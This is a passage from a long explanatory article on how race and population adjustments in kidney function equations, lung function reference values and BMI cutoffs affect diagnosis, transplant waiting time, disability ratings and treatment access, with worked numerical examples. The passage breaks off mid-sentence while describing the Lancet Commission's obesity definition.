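Laboratories have a poor record of replacing old kidney formulas. In guidance on the switch, Miller, Kaufman and colleagues (2022) cite a 2019 survey in which 23% of 6,200 laboratories used an equation that didn't suit modern, standardised creatinine tests. Those laboratories had changed the test but kept the old formula, a mistake that had nothing to do with race.

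The NKF tried to remove the practical obstacles this time. Laboratory and hospital computers identify each kind of result by a code from a shared catalogue called LOINC, and a new code normally takes at least six months to obtain. Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, report that the NKF obtained codes for the new equations within days. It also updated its online calculator and published instructions for laboratories.

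In March 2022, six months after the recommendation, 30.3% of laboratories answering a College of American Pathologists survey had adopted one of the 2021 equations, and 76.9% knew about them. Robeznieks reports in *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* that the College sent the survey to 6,317 laboratories and 68% replied. Small laboratories, such as those in doctors' offices, were under-represented, and those that replied were less likely to have switched. By the College's 2023 survey, 65.8% of laboratories had adopted the creatinine equation, but only 7.3% had adopted the equation that adds cystatin C.

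The latest national figure in the National Kidney Foundation of Michigan's *A Vision for Laboratory Testing for Chronic Kidney Disease in Michigan* (2026) was still the one from 2023. The foundation's own survey, begun in January 2025, found that 5 of 38 Michigan laboratories had not switched. Fewer than half of the hospitals it approached had replied, and those that had not switched may well be less likely to reply. These surveys count laboratories rather than tests. The large national companies have switched, so the share of American patients who receive the new estimate is probably higher than the share of laboratories that report it.

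Some old formulas still in use are hard to find. The Washington State Department of Health's *Laboratory Stewardship in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) warns that small analysers, such as those in emergency departments and cancer clinics, usually have older equations like MDRD built into their software. A laboratory may also have deleted "African American" from its reports without changing the equation. The department advises checking the result for LOINC code 98979-8, because nothing else on the report confirms which equation was used.

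### Why many European laboratories chose differently

The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine looked at the same evidence and kept the 2009 equation, with the race term left out for everybody. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, explains that the federation did so because Black people make up a smaller share of the population in European countries than in the United States, and the 2009 equation is more accurate than the 2021 one for everyone else. The 2021 equation averages the difference between Black and other American patients over the American patient mix. In a country where few patients are Black, it would add an error of about 3 to nearly everyone's result to reduce a larger error for a few. The federation also recommended more use of cystatin C.

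Pottel, Björk, Nyman and colleagues (2020) also published a European equation, EKFC, which covers ages 2 to 90 with a single formula. Among adults, errors of more than 30% were less common by 3.1 percentage points than with the CKD-EPI equation. Their data included no Black patients. When the CKD-EPI group tested several earlier equations developed in mainly white populations, it found larger errors for Black participants.

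*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compares kidney function estimates across ethnic groups in Europe, using data from the multi-ethnic HELIUS study. Without a race term, estimates averaged 8.9 lower in people of African Surinamese origin and 10.4 lower in people of Ghanaian origin than in people of non-African descent. With the multiplier, they averaged 3 to 5 higher. Because the comparisons rest on estimates alone, they can't show which version is closer to actual kidney function. The American multiplier failed in Kinshasa, which is a reason not to assume that either using or removing it suits people of Ghanaian descent in Europe.

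### Referrals and drug doses

The new equation changes who is diagnosed with chronic kidney disease, and it is projected to remove many more diagnoses than it adds. The CKD-EPI group applied the old and new formulas to a national health survey and projected that the number of Black adults with the disease would rise from 4.56 million to 5.18 million, while the number of non-Black adults would fall from 25.17 million to 22.02 million. Williams, who opposed the change, cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose the diagnosis.

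The effect on referrals should be much smaller for Black patients than people suggested in the debate, because few people have estimates close to the referral cutoff of 30. In the same projection, the number of Black adults below 30 rises by about 40,000, or 0.1% of all Black adults, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. The number of other adults below 30 falls by about 290,000. *Potential impact of NICE guidelines on referrals from primary care to nephrology* gives similar results for Britain, where switching from the MDRD equation to the 2021 one would cut the number of patients in the three later stages of the disease by a factor of 1.2 and the number in the last two by a factor of 1.1. Older women would be the most likely to lose a diagnosis.

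All these figures show how many people cross a cutoff, not how many visit a specialist. Those visits also depend on whether a doctor orders the tests and acts on the results, so a change of a few points in the estimate makes no difference to a patient whose doctor never orders the test. In 2022 only about a quarter of adults with diabetes on Michigan's Medicaid programme had both of the tests needed to diagnose kidney disease, according to the National Kidney Foundation of Michigan.

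The new equation gives lower estimates of kidney function for Black patients, which can lead to their being denied a drug or a full dose, and higher estimates for other patients, which can expose them to drugs that failing kidneys clear too slowly. The CKD-EPI group warned of both risks. In practice, the switch left many prescriptions unchanged because pharmacists were still using the 1976 Cockcroft–Gault equation. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for replacing Cockcroft–Gault with the 2021 equation, noting that the older equation was based on data from just 249 white men.

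Pharmacists need one further step, because a standard estimate describes a body with 1.73 square metres of surface and a drug has to be cleared by the body the patient actually has:

GFR for dosing = estimated GFR × body surface area / 1.73

A large man with an estimated GFR of 50 mL/min/1.73 m² and a body surface area of 2.1 m² has a GFR for dosing of about 61 mL/min. For many patients, this adjustment for body size matters more than the choice between the 2009 and 2021 equations.

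### The ban and the duty to search old records

Changing the formula helped patients whose kidneys were still failing, but not those who had already joined the transplant list late. The national transplant network, OPTN, addressed the two problems in separate rules, which Poff (2025) describes in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, a briefing for the network's board.

The first rule banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. Programmes could use any formula without a race variable, so estimates still varied. For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.4, a hospital that deletes the multiplier from the 2009 equation gets an estimate of 19.2, while one that uses the 2021 equation gets 20.5. He qualifies for waiting time only at the first hospital.

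The board approved the remedy for past delays in December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023. Each kidney programme had until 3 January 2024 to tell every candidate about the policy, check its whole waiting list, apply for waiting-time credit for those who qualified and attest that it had done so. Published accounts sometimes confuse the dates. Boston Medical Center's press release *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, for example, dates the remedy to December 2023, only weeks before that deadline.

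To obtain credit for a candidate, a programme needs an old laboratory result that gives an estimate above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). The network then moves the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that result. Like the old formula, the remedy depends on recorded race, because only candidates whom the list records as Black or African American can qualify.

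The duty continues for each new candidate. Poff's briefing proposed that programmes write down how they confirm a candidate's race, which sources they search for old results and how they tell candidates the outcome. It also proposed that they inform everyone who had joined the list since 4 January 2024. Several of the network's committees objected to the extra work of this step, though the patients' committee did not.

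### Who received credit

In the first year, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a modification, according to an analysis by Schold that the University of Colorado Anschutz reported. Some of the other candidates had no claim, because the multiplier had never kept their eGFR above 20 when it mattered, and others probably had a claim but couldn't prove it.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* follows 274 Black patients whom one transplant centre considered eligible for waiting-time credit. Of these, 109 received credit and 104 didn't because the centre could not find the necessary laboratory results. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died. Patients who received no credit were more likely to have only recent blood tests from dialysis, which can't show how well their kidneys worked years earlier. Someone who first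 saw a kidney doctor when dialysis began may have no earlier results. The remedy therefore works less well for people who lacked regular care, whom the health system had already served worst.

Credit at this centre ranged from one month to 21 years, with a median of 1.7 years. The median is longer than the 13 months or so that a man whose GFR falls by 3 a year would lose because of the multiplier. Slower decline accounts for some of the difference, but the credit runs from the old blood test to the original start of waiting time, so it can also include time lost to a late referral. The credit is only rough compensation, because it is generous to some patients and unavailable to others.

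### Measuring the effect on transplants

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main evaluation in March 2026. They analysed 181,314 kidney candidates, 31.1% of whom were Black (HealthDay, 2026). Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received waiting-time modifications, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years.

They used an interrupted time series, a design that projects the trend from before a policy and looks for a break when the policy begins. Its usual form is:

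R(t) = a + b × t + c × D(t) + d × (t − T) × D(t)

R(t) is the transplant rate in month t, and T is the month when the policy starts. D(t) is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. The coefficients a and b describe the old trend, c is the sudden jump, and d is the change in slope. The jump was 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and 0.6 among all others, which was not statistically significant. Rates in both groups then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, so Black candidates kept their gain relative to other candidates.

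The secondary results make it more likely that the policy caused the jump. ConsultantLive, a medical news site, reports that transplants from deceased donors increased among Black candidates while transplants from living donors did not change significantly. Waiting time gives a candidate priority for a deceased donor's kidney but doesn't matter when a relative donates one, so one would expect this pattern if the credit caused the increase. Lyden and colleagues had earlier found a similar rise among Black candidates, using 14 months of data on each side of the policy and adjusting for age, diagnosis, insurance and time on dialysis. Both studies used national transplant data for overlapping periods, so they are only partly independent.

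The design still has weaknesses. The data began in January 2022, which leaves one year to establish the old trend, and the ban on race-based formulas came in the middle of that year. Programmes filed their applications over many months, but the model estimates a jump at a single date. Anything else that favoured Black candidates in early 2023 would also be counted in the 5.3 figure.

It is also hard to tell whether other patients received fewer kidneys as a result. If every extra kidney would otherwise have gone to them, their rate would have fallen by roughly 5.3 × 31.1/68.9, or 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The researchers found no such fall, but their result was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which can't exclude a smaller one. A comparison of group rates also can't identify which patients received a kidney because of their credit, or show that they lived longer. Lyden and colleagues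 found no difference between Black and other candidates in deaths on the waiting list after the policy began, at a time when most people with credit were still waiting.

Neither study covers patients who never reached the waiting list. If the old equation kept a patient from seeing a specialist until they were too ill for surgery, they have no waiting time to correct. Garimella, a kidney specialist who discussed the results with ConsultantLive, thought that getting onto the list was the main remaining obstacle, and not only for Black patients.

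## Lung function reference values set by race

A lung function test measures a patient's breath directly and compares it with the amount a formula predicts for a healthy person. For decades the formulas predicted lower values for Black and Asian people than for white people of the same age, sex and height, so the same breath could be classified as healthy in a Black patient and as impaired in a white one. A laboratory can check an estimate of kidney function against a direct measurement, but a better instrument could not show which lung classification was right, because the breath had already been measured directly and only the prediction differed.

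### Percent of predicted

In spirometry, a patient breathes in fully and blows into a tube as hard and as long as possible, at least three times. The spirometer records the total volume exhaled, or forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume exhaled in the first second (FEV1). A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests narrowed airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Low volumes with a normal ratio can come from stiff lungs, weak muscles or several other causes, and often lead to more tests.

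A volume in litres means little by itself, because tall people have larger lungs than short people and lungs lose capacity with age. Doctors therefore compare it with a prediction:

percent of predicted = 100 × measured volume / predicted volume

The prediction comes from a reference equation, which researchers fit to data from healthy non-smokers. Its inputs are age, sex, height and, in the older equations, race.

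A man with an FEV1 of 3.0 litres and a predicted value of 4.0 litres is at 75% of predicted. If his record lists him as Black and the software cuts the prediction by 15%, to 3.4 litres, the same measurement puts him at 88%. Doctors customarily treat 80% as the bottom of the normal range, so he counts as impaired only without the race adjustment.

Another common cutoff is the lower limit of normal, the value that only 5% of healthy people fall below. In its simplest form it is

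lower limit = predicted volume − 1.645 × SD

where SD is the standard deviation among healthy people of the same age, sex and height. A lower prediction pulls this limit down as well, so switching to it doesn't remove the effect of race.

### How the 15% cut became standard

Thomas Jefferson speculated that Black people's lungs differed from white people's, and defenders of slavery later used lung capacity measurements to justify it. The historian Lundy Braun, quoted in Scientific American's *Removing Race from Tests for Lung Disease Could Benefit Millions*, says that when spirometers reached the United States from Europe, American physicians assumed the readings would differ by race.

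The modern adjustment owes much to Rossiter and Weill's 1974 study of 244 men who had worked with asbestos and had no symptoms (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025, *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*). They found lower average lung volumes in healthy Black men than in healthy white men. They considered social and economic causes but thought these might be unimportant, because so many studies had found the same gap. That reasoning is weak, since poverty and bad air can be just as consistent across studies.

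Rossiter and Weill also found that Black and white men needed the same breathing capacity to reach a given level of exercise. If so, a test of whether someone can do a physical job needs no race adjustment. The guidelines used only their first finding. In 1984 the American Medical Association (AMA) added a fixed percentage cut for Black people to its *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, which doctors use to rate injured workers. The American Thoracic Society, which represents lung specialists, recommended a similar cut in 1986.

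Hankinson, Kinsley and Wagner estimated the gap in lung function at about 15% and thought it most likely came from using standing height to estimate chest size. By this explanation, Black Americans have smaller chests for their height on average. But examiners usually applied the same 15% to everyone, whatever their chest size.

The adjustment could save employers money. In the 1990s, lawyers for the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers in Baltimore could not join a class action because they didn't meet race-specific criteria for impairment. They relied on the AMA and Thoracic Society guidelines and called leading lung specialists in support. Judge Joseph Kaplan rejected the argument in 1999, overruling his own earlier guidance.

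In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published equations for ages 3 to 95 that researchers call GLI-2012. They have separate versions for men and women, and their general form is

log(predicted) = a + b × log(height) + c × log(age) + group term + age correction

The group term is a multiplier, as in the kidney equations, and works much like the old 15% cut. The spirometer now does the calculation. According to Scientific American, most doctors don't know whether their software corrects for race.

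Harvard Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated* includes a case described by Aaron Baugh, a lung specialist at the University of California, San Francisco. A worker with severe symptoms came for a disability assessment, and the spirometer, on which his race was entered as Black, rated his lungs as normal. When he mentioned that one of his parents was white, staff changed the entry to white, and the same measurements then indicated significant disability.

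### The adjustment in workplace law

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a standard since 1978 to protect workers from byssinosis, a lung disease caused by cotton dust. Employers must provide regular lung function tests for exposed workers. Until 2019, the regulation included a race adjustment. The 2018 text of OSHA's *Cotton Dust Standard (29 CFR 1910.1043)* requires examiners to multiply the predicted values for Black workers by 0.85. It also requires employers to send anyone whose FEV1 is below 60% of predicted to a physician for a detailed examination. If the predicted FEV1 before adjustment is 4.0 litres, a white worker would be referred below 2.4 litres, but a Black worker only below 2.04 litres.

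In 2019, OSHA replaced the multiplier with reference values from NHANES III, a national health survey conducted from 1988 to 1994. OSHA's *Standards Improvement Project Phase IV* (2019) bases this choice on recommendations from the federal institute for workplace health research, the thoracic societies and the college of occupational physicians. The NHANES III values also differ by race. The new wording, which Oregon OSHA's *Cotton Dust* (2019) reproduces, requires "race/ethnicity-specific" limits and adds a multiplier of 0.88 for Asian Americans, whom the survey's tables don't cover.

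The Thoracic Society abandoned race-specific values four years later, but the regulation still cites a table printed in 1999. As of June 2026, OSHA listed the 2019 rule as the only amendment to this paragraph. OSHA reopened the standard in *Cotton Dust* (2025), a proposed rule that it presented as a response to outdated technology, but the proposed changes concern respirators and leave the lung test unchanged.

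OSHA estimates that only 3,810 American workers are exposed to cotton dust, so this regulation affects few people directly. But Khazanchi and colleagues found in July 2025 that some programmes of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the federal workplace health institute also required race-based equations. The Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to people who can't work at all, uses the same tables for everyone.

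### One equation for all groups

In 2022 the GLI published GLI-Global, a replacement that does not use race. The researchers used the same data as in 2012, and the result is in effect a weighted average of the old group-specific equations. Like the refitted kidney equation, it sets a single standard between those of the separate groups, and the difference between the groups remains.

If the predictions are 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.4 for a Black man, an equation that averages the two groups with equal weight predicts 3.7 for both. The 80% cutoff falls from 3.20 to 2.96 litres for the white man and rises from 2.72 to 2.96 for the Black man. White men between 2.96 and 3.20 litres are no longer classed as impaired, while Black men between 2.72 and 2.96 now are. A man with 3.0 litres is now at 81% of the predicted value, which is normal regardless of the race on his record.

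The average also depends on how much weight each group gets, and the breath measurements don't determine the right weights. If the GLI had given the white group more weight, the common prediction would be higher and more people of every race would count as impaired.

### Projected changes for 249 million people

In a 2024 study, James Diao, Arjun Manrai and colleagues estimated what the switch would change in the United States. Harvard Medical School summarises the study in *New analysis estimates the effects of race-neutral lung function testing*. The researchers used data from 369,077 people in two American health surveys, a study of heart disease, the UK Biobank and the American lung transplant list. They based the national projections on just one of the surveys, using 17,067 usable breath tests from 2007 to 2012. They calculated each person's results with both equations, then scaled up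 to the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete the test.

| Classification | People whose result may change |
|---|---|
| Lung impairment | 12.5 million |
| Medical impairment rating | 8.16 million |
| Eligibility for firefighting | 2.28 million |
| Severity grade of COPD | 2.05 million |
| Veterans' disability pay | 413,000 |

Findings of low lung volume with a normal ratio rose by 141% among Black people and fell by 69% among white people. Annual disability pay rose by $1.10 billion for Black veterans and fell by $0.52 billion for white veterans. The effect on lung transplants was small. Black and Asian candidates on the 2020 waiting list would have moved up 21 places on average, shortening their expected wait by about four days. The current allocation score, introduced in 2023, doesn't use spirometry.

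The changes go in the same direction among patients whose doctors had ordered a test. *Global, race-neutral reference equations and pulmonary function test interpretation* (2023) compares the two equations in 2,722 Black and 5,709 white people tested at one academic medical centre. Under the race-neutral equation, the share with a restrictive pattern, meaning low lung volume, rose from 26.8% to 37.5% among Black patients and fell from 22.6% to 18.0% among white patients. These changes are proportionally smaller than those in the national projection, perhaps because many people who get tested are ill enough to count as impaired under either equation.

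A lower percentage can help and harm the same person. Consider a Black veteran with an FEV1 of 2.5 litres who wants to be a firefighter. The VA's schedule assigns a disability rating of 10% to an FEV1 of 71–80% of predicted, and 30% to one of 56–70%. The fire service standard that Diao and colleagues used disqualifies anyone below 70%. If nothing else in his results decides the matter, the two equations give:

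| | Race-based | Race-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted FEV1 | 3.4 litres | 3.7 litres |
| Percent of predicted | 74% | 68% |
| Disability rating | 10% | 30% |
| Firefighting | Eligible | Disqualified |

The higher rating is worth about $4,110 a year at 2023 rates, but he can no longer get the job. A white veteran with an FEV1 of 2.75 litres goes from 69% to 74%, which makes him eligible for the job but lowers his rating to 10%.

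Diao and colleagues projected that 754,000 Black adults would lose eligibility for firefighting and 1.27 million white adults would gain it. The country has only about a million firefighters, and Diao told Harvard Public Health that many of these people do not intend to become firefighters.

### The VA's objections

Madhusoodanan reports in *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* that the VA questioned the study's estimates and expected a smaller effect. The study's figures support the VA's doubts about the dollar amounts. Payments would rise by $1.10 billion (17.1%) for Black veterans and fall by $0.52 billion (1.15%) for white veterans. These percentages imply starting totals of about $6.4 billion and $45 billion, respectively. Together, that is around half of the VA's disability compensation in 2022, but respiratory conditions make up less than 5% of the disabilities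 it recognises.

The totals are so high because the model includes a payment to every veteran in the survey whose breath test meets the criteria. Many of them may never have filed a claim, or may have a lung condition unrelated to their service. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. *The Impact of Changing Race-Specific Equations for Lung Function Tests* (Spece, Hee Wai and colleagues, 2024) uses data better suited to this question. Its records cover 44,892 veterans with COPD at 21 facilities and include the share of each veteran's disability that the VA attributes to military service.

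The VA also worried about cancer treatment. Before removing part of a lung, surgeons need to know that the patient can manage with what is left. In a 2023 study, surgeons who read hypothetical cases were less likely to recommend the larger, more effective operation for Black patients when the scores came from race-neutral equations. In January 2024 the VA paused its switch after converting about 30% of its lung laboratories. David Au, a VA lung physician who also worked on the COPD study, told Harvard Public Health that the department feared bringing back a racial gap in cancer treatment that it had closed.

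Other doctors reply that the old scores may have overstated how well Black patients would cope with surgery, so some of those operations may have been a mistake. Hypothetical cases can't settle this because they show only that surgeons respond to the score, not which patients survive and breathe well after each kind of operation. Surgeons also learned their customary cutoffs while using race-adjusted scores, so the cutoffs may need to change along with the equation.

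### What counts as normal

A more accurate equation should better predict illness and death. Diao and colleagues compared the equations on eleven outcomes, including breathlessness, hospital admission, new cases of asthma and COPD, and death. The differences in the C statistic, which is the same as the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, ranged from −0.008 to 0.011. GLI-Global did slightly better at identifying people who had been in hospital, and GLI-2012 at predicting death within 45 days on the transplant list.

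This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the C statistic measures only ranking. A race term hardly changes the ranking within a group, so it matters only when comparing people from different groups. In the UK Biobank, which supplied the data on new asthma and COPD, 95% of participants were white, so the C statistic would hardly have changed even if one equation were better. The equations do differ at a fixed cutoff. For most of these outcomes, GLI-Global correctly flagged more of the Black participants who had the outcome and wrongly flagged more of those who didn't. Among white and Hispanic participants, it flagged fewer of both.

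Khazanchi and colleagues cite a growing body of research in which race-neutral equations predict symptoms and hospital admissions better than race-based ones. Harvard Public Health reports that five such studies persuaded the Thoracic Society to act in 2023, after its working group had failed to agree in 2021. Diao's larger comparison supports a more modest claim, that removing race makes predictions little or no worse.

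The harder problem is choosing healthy people for the reference data. Researchers exclude smokers and people with known lung disease, but they can't exclude everyone whose lungs grew less because of poor nutrition before birth, or who spent years breathing polluted air. If such people are more common in one group, that group's average will be lower, and an equation with a race term will treat the lower average as normal. The equation will then fit the "healthy" sample better but hide the harm. If the gap comes from chest shape, however, removing the race term will label some healthy people as ill. Both causes could contribute to the gap. Nirav Bhakta, who co-chaired the Thoracic Society's working group, told Harvard Public Health that nobody had done the research to find out why the averages differ.

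Different decisions also call for different comparisons. A doctor looking for disease needs a predicted value to judge whether a patient's lungs are worse than they should be. A fire department needs to know whether an applicant can carry a hose up a staircase, a task that is the same for everyone. A fixed requirement in litres, or an exercise test, would suit that purpose better than any percentage of a predicted value. Khazanchi and colleagues add that the link between FEV1 and ability to work was never strong. In early validation studies, estimates of exercise capacity from FEV1 differed from measured capacity by as much as 150%.

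Lung function tests barely detect some conditions, and choosing a different reference equation would not fix this. PBS's *VA faces urgent calls to fix benefits for vets* describes veterans with constrictive bronchiolitis, a disease of the small airways linked to burning waste at military bases. Even severely impaired patients tend to get "normal" results, but the VA proposed to base their compensation mainly on these tests.

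One way to avoid the problem is to compare people's results with their own earlier ones, as the cotton dust standard already does in part. Examiners test workers before a shift and again during or just after it. A drop in FEV1 of 5% or 200 millilitres triggers tests every six months, even if the worker's volume is normal for their group. This detects the effect of dust on a particular day, but self-comparison can't help someone whose first test comes after the damage, so employers and clinics would have to keep early results.

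### Uneven adoption

The Thoracic Society can recommend GLI-Global but can't require it. A manager at the spirometer maker Vyaire told Harvard Public Health that the company supplies the new equation as a free software patch, but laboratories with outdated versions of Windows need a full upgrade and some need new machines. The University of California, San Francisco, switched in March 2024, and Mass General Brigham, a large Boston hospital group, announced its own change in 2025 in *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function*.

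Doctors at hospitals that switched early report little effect on diagnoses. The University of Colorado, which dropped race from the equation in 2022, surveyed about 250 patients and found little change in who was eligible for a transplant. These doctors also look at scans, symptoms and other tests, so a shift of a few points in one number seldom decides a case. Bhakta warns that disability decisions are different, because insurers and government administrators read the impairment level from a chart based on the breath test alone. The hospital reports are therefore weak evidence of the equation's effect on disability decisions, where it matters most.

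Since May 2025, federal rules have required health care providers covered by Section 1557, the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination, to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from the decision tools they use. The guidance lists race-based lung equations as an example. Khazanchi and colleagues were unsure how far the administration would enforce the requirement.

The AMA *Guides* matter more for injured workers, because many states base workers' compensation on them. The *Guides'* editorial panel accepted a proposal in July 2024 to recommend GLI-Global, but a year later the change had not yet appeared in the published text. Some states specify the third, fourth or fifth edition, so a correction to the current sixth edition won't reach workers there unless those states also change their rules. Khazanchi and colleagues also want doctors and agencies to encourage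 workers whom the old equations disadvantaged to seek new ratings, similar to the waiting-time credit for kidney patients. For people who would lose money from the change, they suggest accepting the old equations for a limited period.

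## Body mass index cutoffs applied across populations

Critics of the old kidney and lung formulas objected that they treated patients differently by race. Body mass index (BMI) has attracted the opposite complaint, because doctors usually apply the same cutoffs to everyone. The formula is

BMI = weight in kilograms / (height in metres)²

A person who weighs 80 kg and is 1.75 m tall has a BMI of 80 / 1.75², or 26.1. That counts as overweight, which starts at 25, but not as obesity, which starts at 30. BMI is a proxy for excess body fat, or in many uses for the illness that excess fat causes, and the formula measures neither directly.

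### From the average man to 25 and 30

The Belgian mathematician Adolphe Quetelet devised the ratio now called the body mass index in the 1830s while looking for the proportions of the "average man". He wanted to describe populations, which requires no cutoff. In 1972 the American physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues named the index and compared it with other ratios of weight to height in about 7,400 healthy men from five countries. Mancini, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking adiposity*, report that Keys's team judged it "at least as good as any other relative weight index" as a sign of obesity. The team thought it suitable for studying populations but not for assessing individual patients.

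The cutoffs came two decades later, in 1993, when an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed that overweight start at a BMI of 25, the grade now called obesity at 30, and the most severe grade at 40. *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk* (Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues, 2021) traces the cutoff of 30 to European and American studies that linked BMI to deaths and whose participants were all White. The cutoff of 25 is also based mainly on mortality, and marks roughly where the risk of death starts to rise.

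Later studies support the cutoff of 25 for similar populations. Mancini and colleagues cite pooled data on 1.46 million White adults, whose death rate was lowest at a BMI of 20.0 to 24.9. In another analysis, of 951,455 people who had never smoked, deaths were 7–20% higher among overweight people, 45% higher at a BMI of 30 to 35, and 94% higher at 35 to 40, compared with people at a BMI of 20 to 25. The risk rises steadily, with no jump at 30, so the committee's cutoff there is partly a policy choice. That cutoff also falls at different points on the risk curve for different groups. In American data, the BMI associated with the longest life was about 23–25 for White adults but 23–30 for Black adults.

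### Missing information and unequal risk

BMI has two faults that people often confuse. It does not measure how much of a person's weight is fat or where the fat lies, and the same BMI corresponds to different health risks in different populations. Separate cutoffs for each population can correct the second fault on average, but they cannot correct the first, because BMI is calculated only from height and weight.

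Fat around the abdominal organs does more harm than fat on the hips and thighs. INTERHEART, a study of heart attacks with more than 27,000 participants in 52 countries, compared BMI with waist-to-hip ratio. As Mancini and colleagues describe it, BMI was modestly associated with heart attacks, but the association was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for eight other risk factors. Waist-to-hip ratio remained associated with heart attacks after the same adjustment. The eight factors included diabetes and high blood pressure, two of the ways excess weight damages the heart, so adjusting for them somewhat understates the risk associated with either measure.

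BMI also underestimates fat in older people who have lost muscle and overestimates it in athletes. Athletes are the standard example of BMI's errors, but overestimates like theirs are too rare to matter much in a national count. In American surveys, nearly everyone with a BMI of 30 or more also has a large waist. People who have a lot of abdominal fat but a BMI under 30 far outnumber the exceptions.

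### Cutoffs for Asian populations

In 2004, a WHO consultation addressed unequal risk by using body-fat measurements to recalculate the BMI cutoffs, because Asian people typically have a higher percentage of body fat than White people at the same BMI. WHO, and later the British guideline body NICE, recommended that South Asian and Chinese people get help to change their diet and exercise starting at a BMI of 27.5 instead of 30. The body-fat studies came from China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and Thailand, but none came from South Asia. The consultation also had little or no data on how BMI related to diabetes.

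Caleyachetty and colleagues filled much of this gap with English medical records. They followed 1,472,819 adults who had no type 2 diabetes at the start, using the first BMI their family doctor had recorded between 1990 and 2018. They ignored the year after that measurement because people often lose weight once they learn they have diabetes. Over a median of 6.5 years, doctors diagnosed diabetes in 97,823 of them. For each ethnic group, they fitted a curve of new diagnoses against BMI, adjusted for age and sex. They then found the BMI at which each group's rate matched that of White people with a BMI of 30 and, in a second analysis, 25.

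| Group | People in the study | Same diabetes risk as White people at 30 | Same diabetes risk as White people at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,333,816 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| Black | 49,349 | 28.1 | 23.4 |
| Chinese | 10,934 | 26.9 | 22.2 |
| Arab | 2,764 | 26.6 | 22.1 |
| South Asian | 75,956 | 23.9 | 19.2 |

The official cutoff of 27.5 is close to the Chinese figure but far above the South Asian one. A single "Asian" cutoff therefore repeats, on a smaller scale, the mistake of applying one cutoff to different populations. The figure for Black people also combines groups with different results. Black Caribbean people reached the reference risk at a lower BMI than White people, but Black African and Black British people did not.

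The figures in the table are hard to use as definitions of obesity. The average BMI of the South Asian participants was 25.1, so a cutoff of 23.9 would label the average participant obese. The South Asian equivalent of the overweight cutoff of 25 is 19.2, barely above the underweight range. Fat alone may not explain such a large gap, and Caleyachetty and colleagues leave open how much comes from body composition, diet, exercise or genes. The results also apply only to diabetes. The researchers applied a WHO cutoff based on deaths to a different outcome, and they warn that heart disease or mortality might give other numbers. For deciding whom to test for diabetes, however, 23.9 has much better evidence behind it than 27.5. A smaller London study with 19 years of follow-up put the South Asian figure at 25.2, also well below the official 27.5.

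Take a man of Indian descent who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 79 kg. His BMI is 79 / 2.89 = 27.3.

| Cutoff | Weight at which he reaches it | His result |
|---|---|---|
| 30, standard | 86.7 kg | Overweight |
| 27.5, WHO and NICE for Asian people | 79.5 kg | Just below the trigger |
| 23.9, equal diabetes risk | 69.1 kg | Well above |

He is more than 7 kg below the standard cutoff for obesity but about 10 kg above the equal-risk cutoff. Researchers in East Asia often use another cutoff. *The impact of the Lancet Commission definition of obesity on its prevalence* defines obesity as a BMI of 25 or more, which would include him.

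Lowering a group's cutoff from 30 to 27.5 has the same effect as multiplying its members' BMI by 1.09. This works like the race term in the old kidney equation, except that people get help sooner. Like that term, it is hard to apply to people of mixed descent, whom Caleyachetty and colleagues left out of their study.

### Approval rules for drugs and surgery

BMI is easy to automate because most medical records already contain height and weight. A record system can compute the index and raise an alert at 30 without a doctor's request, and an insurer can check a claim against the same number. *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (Rubino, Cummings and colleagues, 2025), a report for a commission of *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*, describes BMI thresholds as routine in deciding who should have treatment and whose treatment insurers will pay for. According to Caleyachetty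 and colleagues, access to weight management services in England depends largely on BMI cutoffs.

Many of the rules for weight-loss drugs and surgery also require a second disease. Suppose an insurer's software uses this invented but typical rule:

approve if BMI ≥ 30, or if BMI ≥ 27 and the patient has a related disease such as diabetes

The software denies a weight-loss drug to a healthy man with a BMI of 27.3 but approves it if he develops diabetes, which the drug might have helped prevent. It also denies the drug to a woman with a BMI of 29 whose weight has made her hips so painful that she can't bathe without help, unless her condition is on the insurer's list of related diseases. It approves the drug for an athlete with a BMI of 31 and no excess fat, even without a related disease.

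Rubino and colleagues are most concerned about patients like this woman. They argue that requiring a second disease denies care to people whom obesity alone has already made ill. But they reject the simple remedy of declaring that everyone with a BMI of 30 or more has a disease. In some countries that would give 30–40% of the population a diagnosis and a claim to expensive treatment that many may not need.

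### The Lancet Commission's definition

The commission had 58 members and published its answer in January 2025. It defines obesity as excess body fat, and divides it into "clinical obesity", in which the fat has already impaired the body, and "preclinical obesity", in which it has not. A doctor following the report would proceed in this order:

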